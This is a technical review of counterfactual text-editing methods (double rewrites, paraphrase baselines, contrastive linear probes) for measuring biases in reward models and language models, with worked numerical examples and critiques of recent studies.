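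The first assumption is stricter than it has to be. The errors in the estimate cancel as long as the two rewrites are spelled equally well, even if their spelling isn't typical of the editor. In one review, the editor repaired "harpnig on expermient" in the opening sentence, but both rewrites kept "aMny ealry reviewers" and the many later typos. A different reward model, ArmoRM, scored the original 0.0520, the first rewrite 0.0618 and the second 0.0620, so the single-rewrite estimate was about −0.010 and the double-rewrite estimate was nearly zero.

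### Changes that depend on the direction

Suppose a reward model adds 1 point for positive sentiment and 0.05 per word, and subtracts 2 for typos. The editor always corrects typos. It writes 120 words when it makes a review negative and 100 when it makes one positive.

| Text | Sentiment | Typos | Length | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | −2 | 5 | 4 |
| Negative rewrite | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
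| Positive rewrite of the rewrite | 1 | 0 | 5 | 6 |

The true effect of sentiment is 1, but the single-rewrite estimate is −2 and the double-rewrite estimate is 0. The second rewrite removes the effect of the typos but leaves the full effect of the 20 extra words.

A second rewrite can make this kind of error larger. Suppose the originals have no typos, are all 110 words long, and are half positive and half negative, while positive rewrites are 100 words long and negative rewrites are 120. With a single rewrite, the positive version is always 10 words shorter than the negative one, which gives an error of −0.5. With a double rewrite, it is 20 words shorter, and the error is −1. Researchers can check for this problem by running the feature-by-feature comparisons on rewrites in each direction.

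The best-known application of double rewrites, in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025), may have this problem. The paper tested whether reward models and model judges favor answers that are long, formatted as lists, full of jargon, flattering or vague. For each of 100 questions per feature, a model exaggerated the feature in an answer, then rewrote the result to produce a new plain answer. The tested models preferred the list 89.5% of the time and the longer answer 60.1%.

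In the paper's sample pair for length, the short answer says that exercise "strengthens muscles, and reduces stress". The long one mentions "muscular fortification" and lower cortisol levels, so it has more jargon as well as more words. If lengthening usually adds jargon and shortening removes it, the 60.1% reflects both features. This problem affects the comparison with people less, because people judged a sample of the same pairs. Their majority verdict conflicted with the models' preference in 39.4% of cases. Unintended differences within the pairs can't account for that disagreement, but they make it harder to tell which feature caused it.

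Editors may also make the same kind of change on every pass. *ARB* (2026), a dataset for testing detectors of AI-written text, includes rewrites of human texts and of texts that models had written themselves. Rewriting shortened the human texts to 80% of their length and the models' own texts to 89%. An editor that behaved this way would cut a 100-word original to 80 words and then to 71. The two versions in the double-rewrite estimate would still differ by 9 words, compared with 20 for a single rewrite. However, these were general rewrites, and the 89% figure comes from texts the models wrote freely, not from texts that had already been rewritten, so a targeted edit may shorten less.

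If every rewrite shortens the text, the resulting errors can cancel across the dataset, unlike errors from a change that depends on the direction of the rewrite. The second rewrite is positive or negative to match the original, so the shorter of the two rewrites is positive for some examples and negative for others. With equal numbers of positive and negative originals and similar shortening, the average effect is correct even though the effects on the treated and untreated are wrong. Bharadwaj and colleagues can't benefit from this, because their exaggerated answer is always the first rewrite and their plain answer is always the second.

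### Effects that don't add up

The second assumption fails if typos matter more in some texts than in others. Suppose a reward model gives little credit for help that is badly spelled:

| | With typos | Without typos |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful answer | 1 | 4 |
| Unhelpful answer | 0 | 1 |

If the original is a helpful answer with typos, the true effect of its helpfulness is 1 − 0 = 1. Both rewrites are free of typos, so the double-rewrite estimate is 4 − 1 = 3. The single-rewrite estimate compares the original with an unhelpful answer that is free of typos, so it is 1 − 1 = 0.

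The double-rewrite estimate correctly measures how much helpfulness matters in text that the editor has cleaned up, rather than in the original text. This may be the more useful measurement for a reward model that will mostly score a chatbot's well-spelled answers, but not for one that will score posts by people.

### When the second rewrite doesn't restore the property

The method also requires the second rewrite to restore the original value of the target property. Reber and colleagues print ArmoRM's scores for randomly sampled texts, and averaging them by type of original gives the estimates below. The samples are tiny, but readers can compare the numbers with the texts.

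| Target property | Originals | Single rewrite | Double rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Begins with a vowel | 3 reviews that do | −0.021 | 0.000 |
| Length | 4 short answers | 0.029 | 0.004 |
| Helpfulness | 7 helpful answers | 0.038 | 0.000 |

In all three rows, an apparent effect nearly disappears after the second rewrite. This is the right result for the vowels, because the rewrites corrected typos. The correction is also plausible for length, because the editor tidied up casual, badly punctuated answers among the originals. However, two of the three first rewrites for the vowels still began with a vowel, as when "Up until" became "Until", and the method doesn't detect such failures.

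For helpfulness, the second rewrite seems to have removed a real effect. One original summarized the treatments for anxiety in a conversation. The unhelpful version was "There are pills and talking." The second rewrite, which was supposed to make this helpful again, asked the user for more details about the pills. The scores were 0.164, 0.047 and 0.040. In another case, a list of five hit songs with their chart positions became "Here are some songs from the 2000s", and the second rewrite only added that the user might enjoy exploring them. The second rewrite can't recover content that the first one deleted, and the editor didn't see the prompt, so it couldn't look up what the user had asked.

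A double-rewrite estimate is not necessarily better than a single-rewrite estimate just because it is much smaller. The researcher has to check the labels of both rewrites, especially for properties such as helpfulness or detail, where rewriting in one direction destroys information.

A wrong or meaningless label for the original causes the opposite error. One answer called bouillabaisse a "great example" of a seafood soup, but the dataset labeled its sentiment negative. The first rewrite called the soup "wonderful" and the second called it "disappointing". The original and the two rewrites scored 0.100, 0.102 and 0.051 respectively, so the single-rewrite estimate was close to zero and the double-rewrite estimate was 0.052. Neutral texts cause a similar problem. In a question about folding clothes, "always the same size" became "annoyingly the same size" because the editor had to restore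 a negative sentiment that the original never had.

### What the experiments showed

To test the method against a known answer, Reber and colleagues used a DistilBERT sentiment classifier as the reward model and length as the target property. Because the classifier is accurate, lengthening a review should hardly change how positive the classifier rates it. They made 11 versions of an IMDB review dataset. In the first, half the reviews of each sentiment were long. In the last, all the positive reviews were long and all the negative ones short. The paper gives each version's size as 9,374 reviews, but the counts in its table add up to 9,148.

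The naive estimate rose steeply because long reviews were increasingly likely to be positive and short ones negative. The single-rewrite and double-rewrite estimates both stayed close to zero, so this experiment shows the benefit of comparing a text with its own rewrite but gives little evidence about whether rewriting it twice helps further. The classifier is presumably not very sensitive to the spelling and formatting that the editor tidies up.

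A similar experiment used ArmoRM and 5,148 responses from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people had rated each response on several qualities. The researchers made helpfulness increasingly correlated with complexity. The naive estimate of the effect of helpfulness rose again, while both rewrite-based estimates stayed nearly constant, and the double-rewrite estimate changed less. The true effect is unknown, so the estimates could be checked only for stability, which is weaker evidence than accuracy. If the second rewrite regularly failed to restore helpfulness, the double-rewrite estimate would still look stable, because it would be too low by about the same amount in every version of the dataset.

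The vowel experiment is a better test of the second rewrite, because the first letter should not affect the score, while typos clearly do. The test is also favorable to the second rewrite, because an editor can correct a typo only once and there is no reason to expect it to spell better in one direction than in the other.

The researchers also applied the naive and double-rewrite estimates to three reward models in use. For FsfairX, the naive estimate overstated the effect of length. NCSOFT had trained a modified version of FsfairX to remove several suspected biases, including a bias toward length. According to the double-rewrite estimates, the modified model no longer favored length but had begun to penalize complexity. ArmoRM avoided both faults. The naive method also tended to overstate the effects of complexity and helpfulness, but it tended to understate the effect of sentiment, so scaling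 down all the naive estimates would not correct them.

### Comparing the original with its double rewrite

A double rewrite should have the same value of the target property as its original. If both edits changed only the target property, the two texts should also receive about the same score. A researcher who has made the double rewrites only needs to score the originals to check this. If the scores differ systematically, at least one of the two edits changed something else or failed to restore the target, and single rewrites are suspect.

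Reber and colleagues found such differences when they changed the length of answers from ELI5, a collection of simple explanations, and the sentiment of chatbot responses. For ELI5, the two distributions of scores looked only slightly misaligned, but single and double rewrites gave very different estimates of the effect of length. As with length, comparing the scores within pairs is better.

Using two rewrites instead of one can reverse the sign of the estimated effect, as it did for one ELI5 answer. The answer explains in about 70 words why people shake their limbs after stretching, and its first sentence ends with a raw link. ArmoRM scored it 0.113. A longer version of roughly 115 words scored 0.127, and the shortened rewrite of that version scored 0.138. The longer version appears to gain 0.013 points when compared with the original, but loses 0.011 when compared with the shortened rewrite.

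But matching scores don't show that the edits changed only the target property. In the example with 100 and 120 words, a positive original of 100 words without typos would get exactly its old score again, even though the negative version was longer. The score can also return to about its old level when the final text differs from the original. A mildly favorable review called a film "well crafted" but complained about its "jumble of subplots". After two rewrites, the film was "beautifully crafted" and the story "a rich tapestry of subplots", but the score had barely moved, from 0.1127 to 0.1131. A different model could respond strongly to the added enthusiasm, so researchers have to repeat the check for each model they study.

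### Other ways to handle imperfect rewrites

As of late 2026, no independent group seems to have repeated the comparison of single and double rewrites. Bharadwaj and colleagues used the method but did not test what the second rewrite added, and other researchers have chosen different safeguards.

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) rewrites each response only once but tests edits in both directions. It starts with two responses to the same prompt and a behavior that might explain why one scored higher, such as giving a precise range of uncertainty. A model adds the behavior to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one. The explanation counts as confirmed only if adding the behavior raises the score and removing it lowers the score. For the best explainer of FsfairX, 65% of explanations passed the addition test, 59% passed the removal test and 48% passed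 both.

Requiring the score to fall when the behavior is removed and rise when it is added protects against an editor whose polish raises every score. If polishing adds 0.02 points and the behavior has no effect, removing the behavior will raise the score and the explanation will fail. But this protection is limited because the scores determine which response gets which edit. The behavior is added to the lower-scoring response, which is more likely to have typos that an edit corrects. It is removed from the higher-scoring response, which is more likely to have unusually attractive formatting that an edit may make plainer. Both scores could then move in the expected directions even if the behavior didn't matter. He and colleagues reduce this risk by directing the editor to the passages where the behavior appears. Double rewrites would reduce it further, since both texts being compared would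 come from the editor.

*VoirDire* (2026) uses rewrites to find features that sway model judges but shouldn't, and it allows for some remaining errors. It splits the change in the judges' scores into the effect of the intended change, accidental changes to the quality under evaluation, other unintended changes, and noise. A theorem from linear algebra then bounds how far the last three can distort the estimated pattern of bias. The bound doesn't require these errors to cancel, but it does require them to be small compared with the effect of the intended change, which someone still has to show.

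Another option is to adjust for the unintended changes statistically. In *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) generate texts that vary in a chosen feature and show that simple comparisons between them are substantially biased, because each text contains other features along with the chosen one. They address this with residualization, which generally means subtracting what the other features predict and analyzing the remainder. Residualization can address differences that depend on the direction of the edit, which double rewriting leaves in place, but only to the extent that it captures them.

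## How much would a harmless edit of the same size have changed?

Language models often change their answers after edits that shouldn't matter. If a researcher changes only a patient's gender and gets a different diagnosis, the model may have reacted to the gender or just to the new wording. Yang, Levy and colleagues (*Compared to What?*, 2026) tested this on 919 exam questions from MedQA, each of which describes a patient and asks for a diagnosis. They left out questions for which gender is medically relevant. An 8-billion-parameter version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers when they swapped the patient's gender, and 14.1% when they kept the gender and reworded part of one sentence. The 14.9% figure by itself is therefore weak evidence of gender bias.

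They conclude that researchers should credit a change in output to the target property only when it exceeds what a meaning-preserving edit of the same size would cause. A 70-billion-parameter version narrowly passed that test, changing 7.4% of its answers after gender swaps and 6.0% after paraphrases (*p* = 0.038).

### One property, many wordings

The argument comes from epidemiology. VanderWeele and Hernan (2011), in *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment*, discuss an operation that several surgeons perform. If patients do better with one surgeon than with another, "the effect of surgery" has no single value. Let *Y*(*a*, *k*) be a patient's outcome after treatment *a* in version *k*. *Treatment variation irrelevance* is the assumption that

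*Y*(*a*, *k*) = *Y*(*a*, *k*′)

for any two versions *k* and *k*′, so that it doesn't matter who operates. A *compound treatment* is one that people can carry out in many ways. *Compound treatments and transportability of causal inference* (2011) uses the example of preventing obesity, which could mean a diet, exercise or something else.

When a text is edited, the target property is the treatment, and each wording that expresses it is a version of that treatment. An editor can present a patient as female by changing the pronouns, adding the word "female" or choosing a woman's name. Each option also changes which words the text contains and how common they are, so every edit combines a change in the target property with a particular change in wording.

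Different ways of indicating the same property can have very different effects. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) sent three models 14.8 million requests for advice on health, salaries and legal problems. They indicated the user's race by a name, a dialect, an earlier conversation or an explicit label, and measured how each cue shifted the answers. The shifts for Black and White users had a correlation of about 0.98 when the type of cue was the same, but shifts from different types of cue had a correlation of only about 0.66 for users of the same race. In eight of nine combinations of task and model, at least two cues led to opposite conclusions about the direction of the racial difference. These cues differ far more than two ways of changing a pronoun, since an earlier conversation also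 adds length and new topics. The wording of a minimal pair should matter less, but given these results, researchers can't assume it has no effect.

One remedy is to repeat the experiment with several wordings and check that the effect stays the same. Yang and colleagues instead average the change over the wordings in their edits and test whether that average exceeds the effect of rewording alone.

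### Making a paraphrase of the same size

For each edit, Yang and colleagues calculated the share of tokens it changed. They then had GPT-5.2 paraphrase the original text, changing the same share of tokens. A program measured each attempt and returned the result to the model, which had up to 50 attempts to get within 0.5 percentage points of the target. If every attempt missed, they used the closest one that didn't exceed the target.

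One of the texts is a post by a 28-year-old woman whose arms sometimes hurt when she sneezes. Swapping the gender changes one of its 58 tokens, or 1.7%. The matching paraphrase also changes one token, turning "a somewhat intense ache" into "a fairly intense ache".

The harmless edit has to be the same size as the counterfactual edit because larger paraphrases change more answers. Yang and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B whether patients could look after themselves at home. Rewording 5% of the tokens changed 6% of the answers, and rewording 60% changed 14%. A one-word gender swap would therefore look harmless compared with a paraphrase of the whole text, and an extensive rewrite would look influential compared with a one-word paraphrase.

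### Changes that don't flip the answer

In these experiments, the flip rate is the share of prompts for which the model's answer changes after the edit. It doesn't measure changes in confidence that leave the answer the same. If the probability of "yes" falls from 0.95 to 0.85, "yes" is still the more likely answer, so the prompt isn't counted.

*Jensen–Shannon divergence* (JSD) compares the probabilities themselves. Let *P* and *Q* be the model's probabilities for the possible answers before and after the edit, and let *M* be their average. Then

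JSD = ½ Σ *P*(*k*) log₂[*P*(*k*)/*M*(*k*)] + ½ Σ *Q*(*k*) log₂[*Q*(*k*)/*M*(*k*)],

where the sums run over the answers *k*. The result is 0 if the probabilities are identical and 1 if the two distributions have no answer in common.

| Probability of "yes" | Does the likelier answer change? | JSD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 → 0.85 | No | 0.021 |
| 0.52 → 0.48 | Yes | 0.001 |

The first change is about 18 times as large by this measure, but only the second one counts as a flip.

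For each prompt, Yang and colleagues subtracted the paraphrase's JSD from the targeted edit's JSD. They then used a one-sided paired *t*-test to check whether the average difference was above zero. In simulations with a known effect, JSD detected moderate effects that the flip rate mostly missed. Calculating JSD requires the model's probabilities, which users of closed models such as Claude can't see.

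### The medical results after the comparison

Yang and colleagues used this procedure to re-examine a claim about medical advice. In *The MedPerturb Dataset*, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) had swapped or removed the gender in 100 patient descriptions and made the patients sound uncertain or more expressive. They asked four models and a group of medical students whether each patient could manage at home, should visit a clinic, and needed tests or other resources. The models' answers before and after an edit agreed less closely than the students' did, so the researchers concluded that gender and style influence models more than people.

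Yang and colleagues ran 120 tests on Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, covering four kinds of edit, three questions and five measures. Only five tests showed a significantly larger change than the matched paraphrases did. All five involved the 8B model and the "colorful" edits, which add exclamations and words like "really". On the question about managing at home, these edits flipped the answer 17 percentage points more often than the matched paraphrases did. Neither kind of gender edit had a significant effect beyond that of paraphrasing.

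A simpler baseline would have made the style edits' effect on the larger model look bigger. Yang and colleagues also tried adding the sentence "A family member came with me to the appointment." to the original texts. Colorful edits flipped answers about managing at home more often than this addition did, by 26 percentage points on the smaller model and 10 on the larger one. Compared with matched paraphrases, the excess on the larger model was only 2 points.

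The new analysis weakens the claim that the models reacted to gender in particular. It doesn't refute the comparison with people, because the medical students never saw the paraphrases. The models could still be less consistent than people whenever the wording changes.

### Random variation is a lower bar

Some answers change even when the prompt stays the same, because models usually choose their words partly at random. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran a clinical agent ten times on each of 16 invented cases. Two runs on the same case led to different decisions 8.7% of the time. Across six models, the rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%.

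*Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) describes an experiment that avoids this problem by turning off random sampling. The researchers add a phrase, such as one about the patient's insurance, and attribute any change in the urgency rating to that phrase. Without randomness, the added text must have caused the change. But a neutral phrase of the same length might have changed the rating too, so the result alone doesn't show that the model reacted to the insurance.

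In Yang and colleagues' medical experiment, the edit changed the answers by more than random variation would in 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model. In 12 of those 14, the edit did not change the answers significantly more than the paraphrases did on any of the five measures. The two comparisons use different statistics, so the stricter baseline may not account for the whole drop from 14 to 2.

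### Can the test detect a real effect?

A test that finds almost nothing may be too insensitive. As a positive control, Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender and asked, "Is this patient male?" The smaller Llama model changed 87% of its answers and the larger one 96%, which were 84 and 96 points above their paraphrase rates. This is a very easy test, since the edit reverses the correct answer. As a negative control, they asked the same question after making the patient one year older. This had no clear effect, although one of the five measures was just significant for the smaller model (*p* = 0.046).

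Occupations provide a harder one. Yang and colleagues took 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses from a collection called Bias-in-Bios, with equal numbers of men and women in each profession. Two Qwen3 models had to choose the person's profession. The outcome was the log-odds of "professor", the natural logarithm of its probability divided by that of "nurse". For each biography, the researchers subtracted the log-odds for the paraphrase from the log-odds for the gender-swapped version and fitted

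Δ = *β* × *d* + error,

where Δ is this difference and *d* is +1 for a swap to female and −1 for a swap to male. They found a *β* of about −0.5, so making a person female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by half a unit. If the model had been undecided, this would reduce the probability from 50% to 38%.

Most biographies were far from that point. The log-odds had a standard deviation of roughly 15 to 20, so a shift of 0.5 rarely changed the answer. For the larger Qwen model, gender swaps flipped only 0.7 percentage points more answers than paraphrases did. The gender effect is real but small, and a researcher who looked only at flip rates could easily have dismissed it.

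### Equal flip rates can hide a bias

The regression detects the effect of gender so clearly because it accounts for the direction of each change. Gender consistently shifts the log-odds in one direction, while rewording may raise them for one biography and lower them for another, so the changes from rewording mostly cancel over thousands of biographies.

JSD and the flip rate don't measure the direction of a change, which limits what the medical results can show. Suppose a gender swap and a paraphrase each change 40 of 400 recommendations, a flip rate of 10%. The paraphrase changes 20 from "yes" to "no" and 20 from "no" to "yes". The swap changes 30 from "yes" to "no" and 10 the other way, so 20 more patients go without the recommendation. *McNemar's test*, which compares the counts in the two directions, gives *p* ≈ 0.002 for the swap.

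The same limitation affects another result in *Compared to What?*. In 70 yes-or-no decisions taken from the benchmark DiscrimEval, describing the person in question as Black instead of white raised the larger Llama model's log-odds of "yes" by 1.00 on average. Yet none of the 14 changes of race, gender or age that Yang and colleagues tested had a significantly larger effect than a matched paraphrase did. Their five measures don't record whether the answer moved toward "yes" or "no", so the test could have missed a consistent preference. They did not use the regression here because every profile is compared with a single reference, a white man aged 60. They could still have run a paired test on the signed differences in log-odds.

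Flip rates are also insensitive to small effects when answers are random. Bellibatlu and colleagues show that for a yes-or-no decision, the expected rate of disagreement between one run before the edit and one after it is

average random disagreement + *δ*²,

where *δ* is the change in the probability of "yes". If an edit raises this probability from 0.5 to 0.6, the average random disagreement is 49%, and the edit raises the total only to 50%. They therefore recommend testing for a direction instead of treating a flip rate within the random range as evidence of fairness.

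### Objections to the paraphrase baseline

A paraphrase may change the meaning. In the post about sneezing, "fairly intense" could suggest slightly worse pain than "somewhat intense", and a doctor might reasonably respond to the difference. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that such changes inflate the baseline. This makes the test conservative, because the targeted edit's effect has to exceed a baseline that includes a real medical effect as well as the effect of rewording. Clinicians could reduce this problem by removing paraphrases that alter the case.

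Large edits have the opposite problem, because their paraphrases are often too small. For edits that changed more than a fifth of the tokens, only 22% of the paraphrases were within the permitted 0.5 points of their target size, compared with 98% for gender edits, and the rest were all too small. In the post about sneezing, the colorful edit required 222 token changes, but the best paraphrase made 142. A paraphrase that is too small makes the targeted edit look more influential, so the five significant results for colorful edits deserve some caution. But half of the colorful edits had paraphrases that reached at least 97% of the target size, and Yang and colleagues doubt that the mismatch explains the effect.

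Two edits of the same size can also differ in other ways. A gender swap may change pronouns throughout a text, while the MedQA paraphrases changed a single sentence. Bellibatlu and colleagues include a control that varies a sham attribute instead of a real one. This control may resemble a demographic edit more closely than a paraphrase does.

The medical samples were also small. If gender edits flipped 15 of 100 answers, paraphrases flipped 5, and the flips were independent, the *p*-value would be about 0.008. That is above the 0.004 threshold that Yang and colleagues used to correct for multiple tests, so even a threefold difference could go undetected. MedQA has more cases, but the published *p*-value for the smaller model implies a 95% interval of roughly −2 to +3 percentage points for the difference in flip rates, so the data can't rule out that gender swaps flip 3 more answers per hundred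 than paraphrases do. Showing that any excess is negligible would require an equivalence test with a limit chosen in advance.

A model can still be unacceptable when the target edit changes its output no more than a harmless edit does. If a diagnosis changes with the patient's gender when gender is irrelevant, the patient has reason to complain even if a paraphrase would also have changed it. The comparison suggests that the fault may be general instability, which needs a different remedy than a specific bias.

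### Paraphrase baseline or double rewrite?

The double rewrites used by Reber and colleagues cancel changes that the editor makes in both directions, such as correcting typos. A paraphrase baseline shows whether the targeted edit changes the model's output more than a paraphrase usually does, but it doesn't cancel any changes in individual pairs.

If an editor changes only "he" to "she", a double rewrite restores the original exactly and adds no information. A paraphrase can still show that the model changes its answer just as often after any one-word edit. If the editor also corrects 20 typos, a double rewrite is better, because a paraphrase of the same size accounts for the corrections only if they affect the model as much as the rewording does.

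A researcher can combine the two by comparing the difference between the first and second rewrites with the difference between two paraphrases of matching size. The same editor should write all four texts. In the MedPerturb comparison, Llama 3 8B wrote the gender edits and GPT-5.2 the paraphrases, so the two sets may also differ in style.

Neither method detects an off-target change that depends on the direction of the edit. For example, if an editor adds a mention of children only when it makes a person female, the model's output may well change more than it would for a paraphrase. The researcher would then attribute the effect of mentioning children to gender.

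## What does a linear probe learn from pairs that differ in more than the target?

If an editor mentions children whenever it makes a person female, a probe trained on its pairs will respond to mentions of children as well as to gender. Adding more pairs from the same editor doesn't fix this.

### More pairs remove noise but not bias

Take the activations for the version of text *i* that has the target property and subtract those for the version that doesn't. The difference has three parts:

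*d*ᵢ = *t* + *s* + *e*ᵢ.

Suppose the difference within pair *i* is *t* + *s* + *e*ᵢ, where *t* is the shift caused by the target property, *s* is the average off-target shift that accompanies it, and *e*ᵢ is noise that varies between pairs and averages zero. The mean difference over *n* pairs is *t* + *s* plus the average noise, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*. A larger dataset therefore gives a more precise estimate of *t* + *s*, which is the wrong direction unless *s* is zero.

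The table gives the approximate cosine between the mean difference and *t* when *t* has length 1.0, *s* has length 0.4 and is perpendicular to *t*, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 in each of 4,096 activations. A cosine of 1 means that the probe has found exactly the right direction.

| Pairs | Editor with the off-target shift | Editor without it |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| 160 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
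| 1,600 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Unlimited | 0.93 | 1.00 |

With 16 pairs, noise hides the difference between the two editors. With 1,600, the first editor's pairs have almost reached their limit.

### A probe can order every pair correctly and still be wrong

A probe direction that has a cosine of 0.93 with the target direction can still give misleading scores, depending on how much the off-target feature varies in the texts being scored. In an example with only two coordinates, one for the target and one for length, each edit that adds the target property raises the first by 1.0 and the second by 0.4. The mean-difference direction is then (1, 0.4), so a text's score is its target coordinate plus 0.4 times its length coordinate.

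On a held-out pair from the same editor, the version with the property always scores higher, by 1 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 1.16 points. The probe orders every pair correctly. Now suppose that new texts have target values of +0.5 or −0.5 and that their length coordinate varies independently, with a mean of zero and an SD of 2. Length then adds noise with an SD of 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 to the score, and the probe's accuracy is

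Φ(0.5/0.8) = Φ(0.625) ≈ 73%.

The clean direction, (1, 0), also orders every held-out pair correctly, so accuracy on held-out pairs doesn't distinguish the two probes. But the clean direction classifies 100% of the new texts correctly.

The worse direction may even score higher on held-out pairs. If the differences within pairs also contain independent noise with an SD of 0.5 in each coordinate, the contaminated direction orders 98.4% of held-out pairs correctly and the clean one 97.7%, because length is still a useful clue when the same editor writes the test pairs.

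Scoring the held-out texts one at a time gives an earlier warning. If the originals vary in length as much as the new texts do, a single threshold classifies only about 77% of them correctly, even though the probe orders every pair correctly. The low accuracy shows that something is wrong, but a clean probe for a weak signal could have the same accuracy.

Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, found that probes on real models were much more accurate with pairs than with single texts. Merin made ten copies of each of a set of mathematics problems, identical except for one digit, and tried to read that digit from the activations at the end of the prompt. When the average of the ten copies was subtracted first, probes identified the digit 79% to 88% of the time on average in three models. Probes given one prompt at a time identified it 12% to 27% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.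 The digit does affect the activations, but its effect is small compared with that of everything else that varies between problems, which the subtraction removes. Success on pairs therefore shows that the information is present, but not that a probe can read it from a new text.

### Rescaling by natural variation

*LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) distinguishes two directions that researchers often treat as one. The first is the direction in which an edit moves a text's activations, which the mean difference estimates. The second, which is the one required for classification, is perpendicular to the boundary between the two classes. In the length example, edits move texts along (1, 0.4), but that boundary depends only on the target.

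*Whitening* is one way to get from the first direction to the second. It rescales the activations so that every direction has the same variance and no two are correlated. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, show why this can help. Standard training penalizes large weights, and a probe needs smaller weights to separate two classes along a direction in which the activations vary widely. Training therefore favors such directions even when they carry a spurious feature. In a simulation with 1,000 training examples, the spurious feature agreed with the label 90% of the time in training and 50% in testing. Probes on whitened data were nearly always right as long as there were fewer irrelevant dimensions than examples, while ordinary probes relied heavily on the spurious feature.

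For the length example, whitening means dividing each part of the shift by that coordinate's variance in natural text. The target part becomes 1.0/0.25 = 4 and the length part becomes 0.4/4 = 0.1. The resulting direction, (4, 0.1), classifies nearly all the new texts correctly. The variances have to come from whole texts, because subtracting one version from the other removes most of the natural variation in length.

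Whitening makes the probe worse if the off-target feature hardly varies in natural text, which may be true of an editor's stylistic quirks. If the feature's SD is 0.2 instead of 2, the second weight becomes 0.4/0.04 = 10 and accuracy falls to 84%, while the plain mean difference would have classified nearly every text correctly. In Holstege and colleagues' simulation, the spurious feature disagreed with the label in 10% of training examples, so the probe could learn that the feature was unreliable. Many edited datasets lack such examples.

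### How far did recent studies test from their training pairs?

The empathy probes in *Detecting and Steering LLMs' Empathy in Action* (Cadile, 2025) had the smallest difference between training and test data. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4 Turbo took turns writing 50 pairs of responses to five scenarios, such as a game in which the player can collect points or help somebody in distress. In each pair, one response followed an instruction to put human wellbeing first, and the other to put efficiency first. Cadile computed the mean difference on 35 pairs and tested it on the other 15. At the best layer, the AUC was between 0.996 and 1.00 in three models.

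Alternating the generators makes the probe less likely to have learned one model's quirks. But both generators had the same instructions and scenarios, so empathy could come with a warmer tone or a longer answer in both the training and test pairs. Cadile removed 41 words such as "compassion" from the test texts, and the AUC stayed at 1.0 in the one model tested this way. Random directions had an average AUC of 0.50. Neither check rules out length or tone, because removing "compassion" from a long, warm answer leaves it long and warm, and a random direction is unlikely to measure length. Comparing the length and tone of the two texts in each pair would have addressed this directly.

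Cadile also had people score 12 responses written by a different model, Phi-3. The Phi-3 probe correlated with their scores at 0.71, but the Qwen 2.5 7B probe correlated at −0.06, despite its AUC of 1.0 on held-out pairs. Cadile attributes this to models representing empathy along different directions, but that can't explain the result, because the Qwen probe was trained on Qwen's own activations. The Qwen probe may have learned an off-target feature, but the low correlation could also be due to chance, since with 12 texts the 95% interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.5.

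Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied whether models represent the difference between a test and ordinary use, and tested a probe on texts much less similar to their pairs. They used 16 pairs from earlier work, each giving the same task in two frames, such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". They computed the mean difference in activations at the last token and applied it to real conversations and to questions from MASK, a benchmark for honesty. In all six models, the AUC at the best layer was above 0.7.

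The researchers say the pairs match in style, length and topic, and conclude that surface features are unlikely to dominate the direction. They don't support this with measurements, which would be easy to make for 16 pairs. The test conversations and benchmark questions differ in topic, style and length, as the researchers acknowledge, so an AUC of 0.7 may partly reflect those differences. At several layers, particularly in the Olmo models, the AUC was below 0.5, meaning the probe tended to rank benchmark questions as more like ordinary use than the real conversations were. This suggests that something besides evaluation affects the scores.

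Testing a probe on new subjects does not reveal a confound that is also present in the test texts. In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) trained a separate probe on honest and false answers about each of three subjects (geography, science and history), with 12 facts per subject. Every probe had an AUC of 1.0 on the other two subjects. But all the false answers followed a role-play prompt and all the honest ones followed a short, direct question, so Nyoma warns that the probes may have learned to recognize the role-play. The average AUC was 0.93 when only the model family changed, and 0.82 when the method of eliciting lies changed too.

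Nyoma did control for length when testing a different measure, *residual rank*, which is the share of the hidden states' total strength outside their eight strongest directions. Nyoma padded 20 honest prompts with the word "Note:" until they were as long as the prompts for lies. All 20 lies still had the higher residual rank, but the average gap fell from about 0.078 to 0.059, so length accounts for perhaps a quarter of it. The padding also introduced a new difference, because only the honest prompts contained strings of "Note:". Adding filler to both prompts would have avoided this. The result does not show whether the linear probe detects length or role-play.

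The first dataset in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) had 240 pairs such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman", drawn from 1,200 pairs filtered with a language model's help. A probe averaged 96% accuracy across layers, but a classifier given only which words occurred reached 86%, so the probe may largely have learned to detect the edited word. The dataset also allowed one sentence in a pair to be up to 1.5 times as long as the other. This limits the length difference within each pair but doesn't balance it across pairs, so the morally loaded sentence could have been the longer one every time.

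Reblitz-Richardson then wrote 200 pairs in which the moral verdict depends more on context. In one pair, someone gives the last loaf of bread to a "hungry" or a "wealthy" stranger. In another, someone lies to "protect" or to "humiliate" a brother. A probe trained on three of the four kinds of pair was tested on the fourth, which shared almost none of its edited words with those three. The probe was right 85% of the time, compared with 60% for the word-based classifier.

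General sentiment could explain some of this, because "humiliate" is more unpleasant than "protect", and a language model represents this difference even for words absent from the probe's training data. Sentiment can't easily explain all of it, because in the pairs about who receives help, the moral version often has the sadder word, such as "hungry", yet accuracy was at least 80% on every held-out kind of pair.

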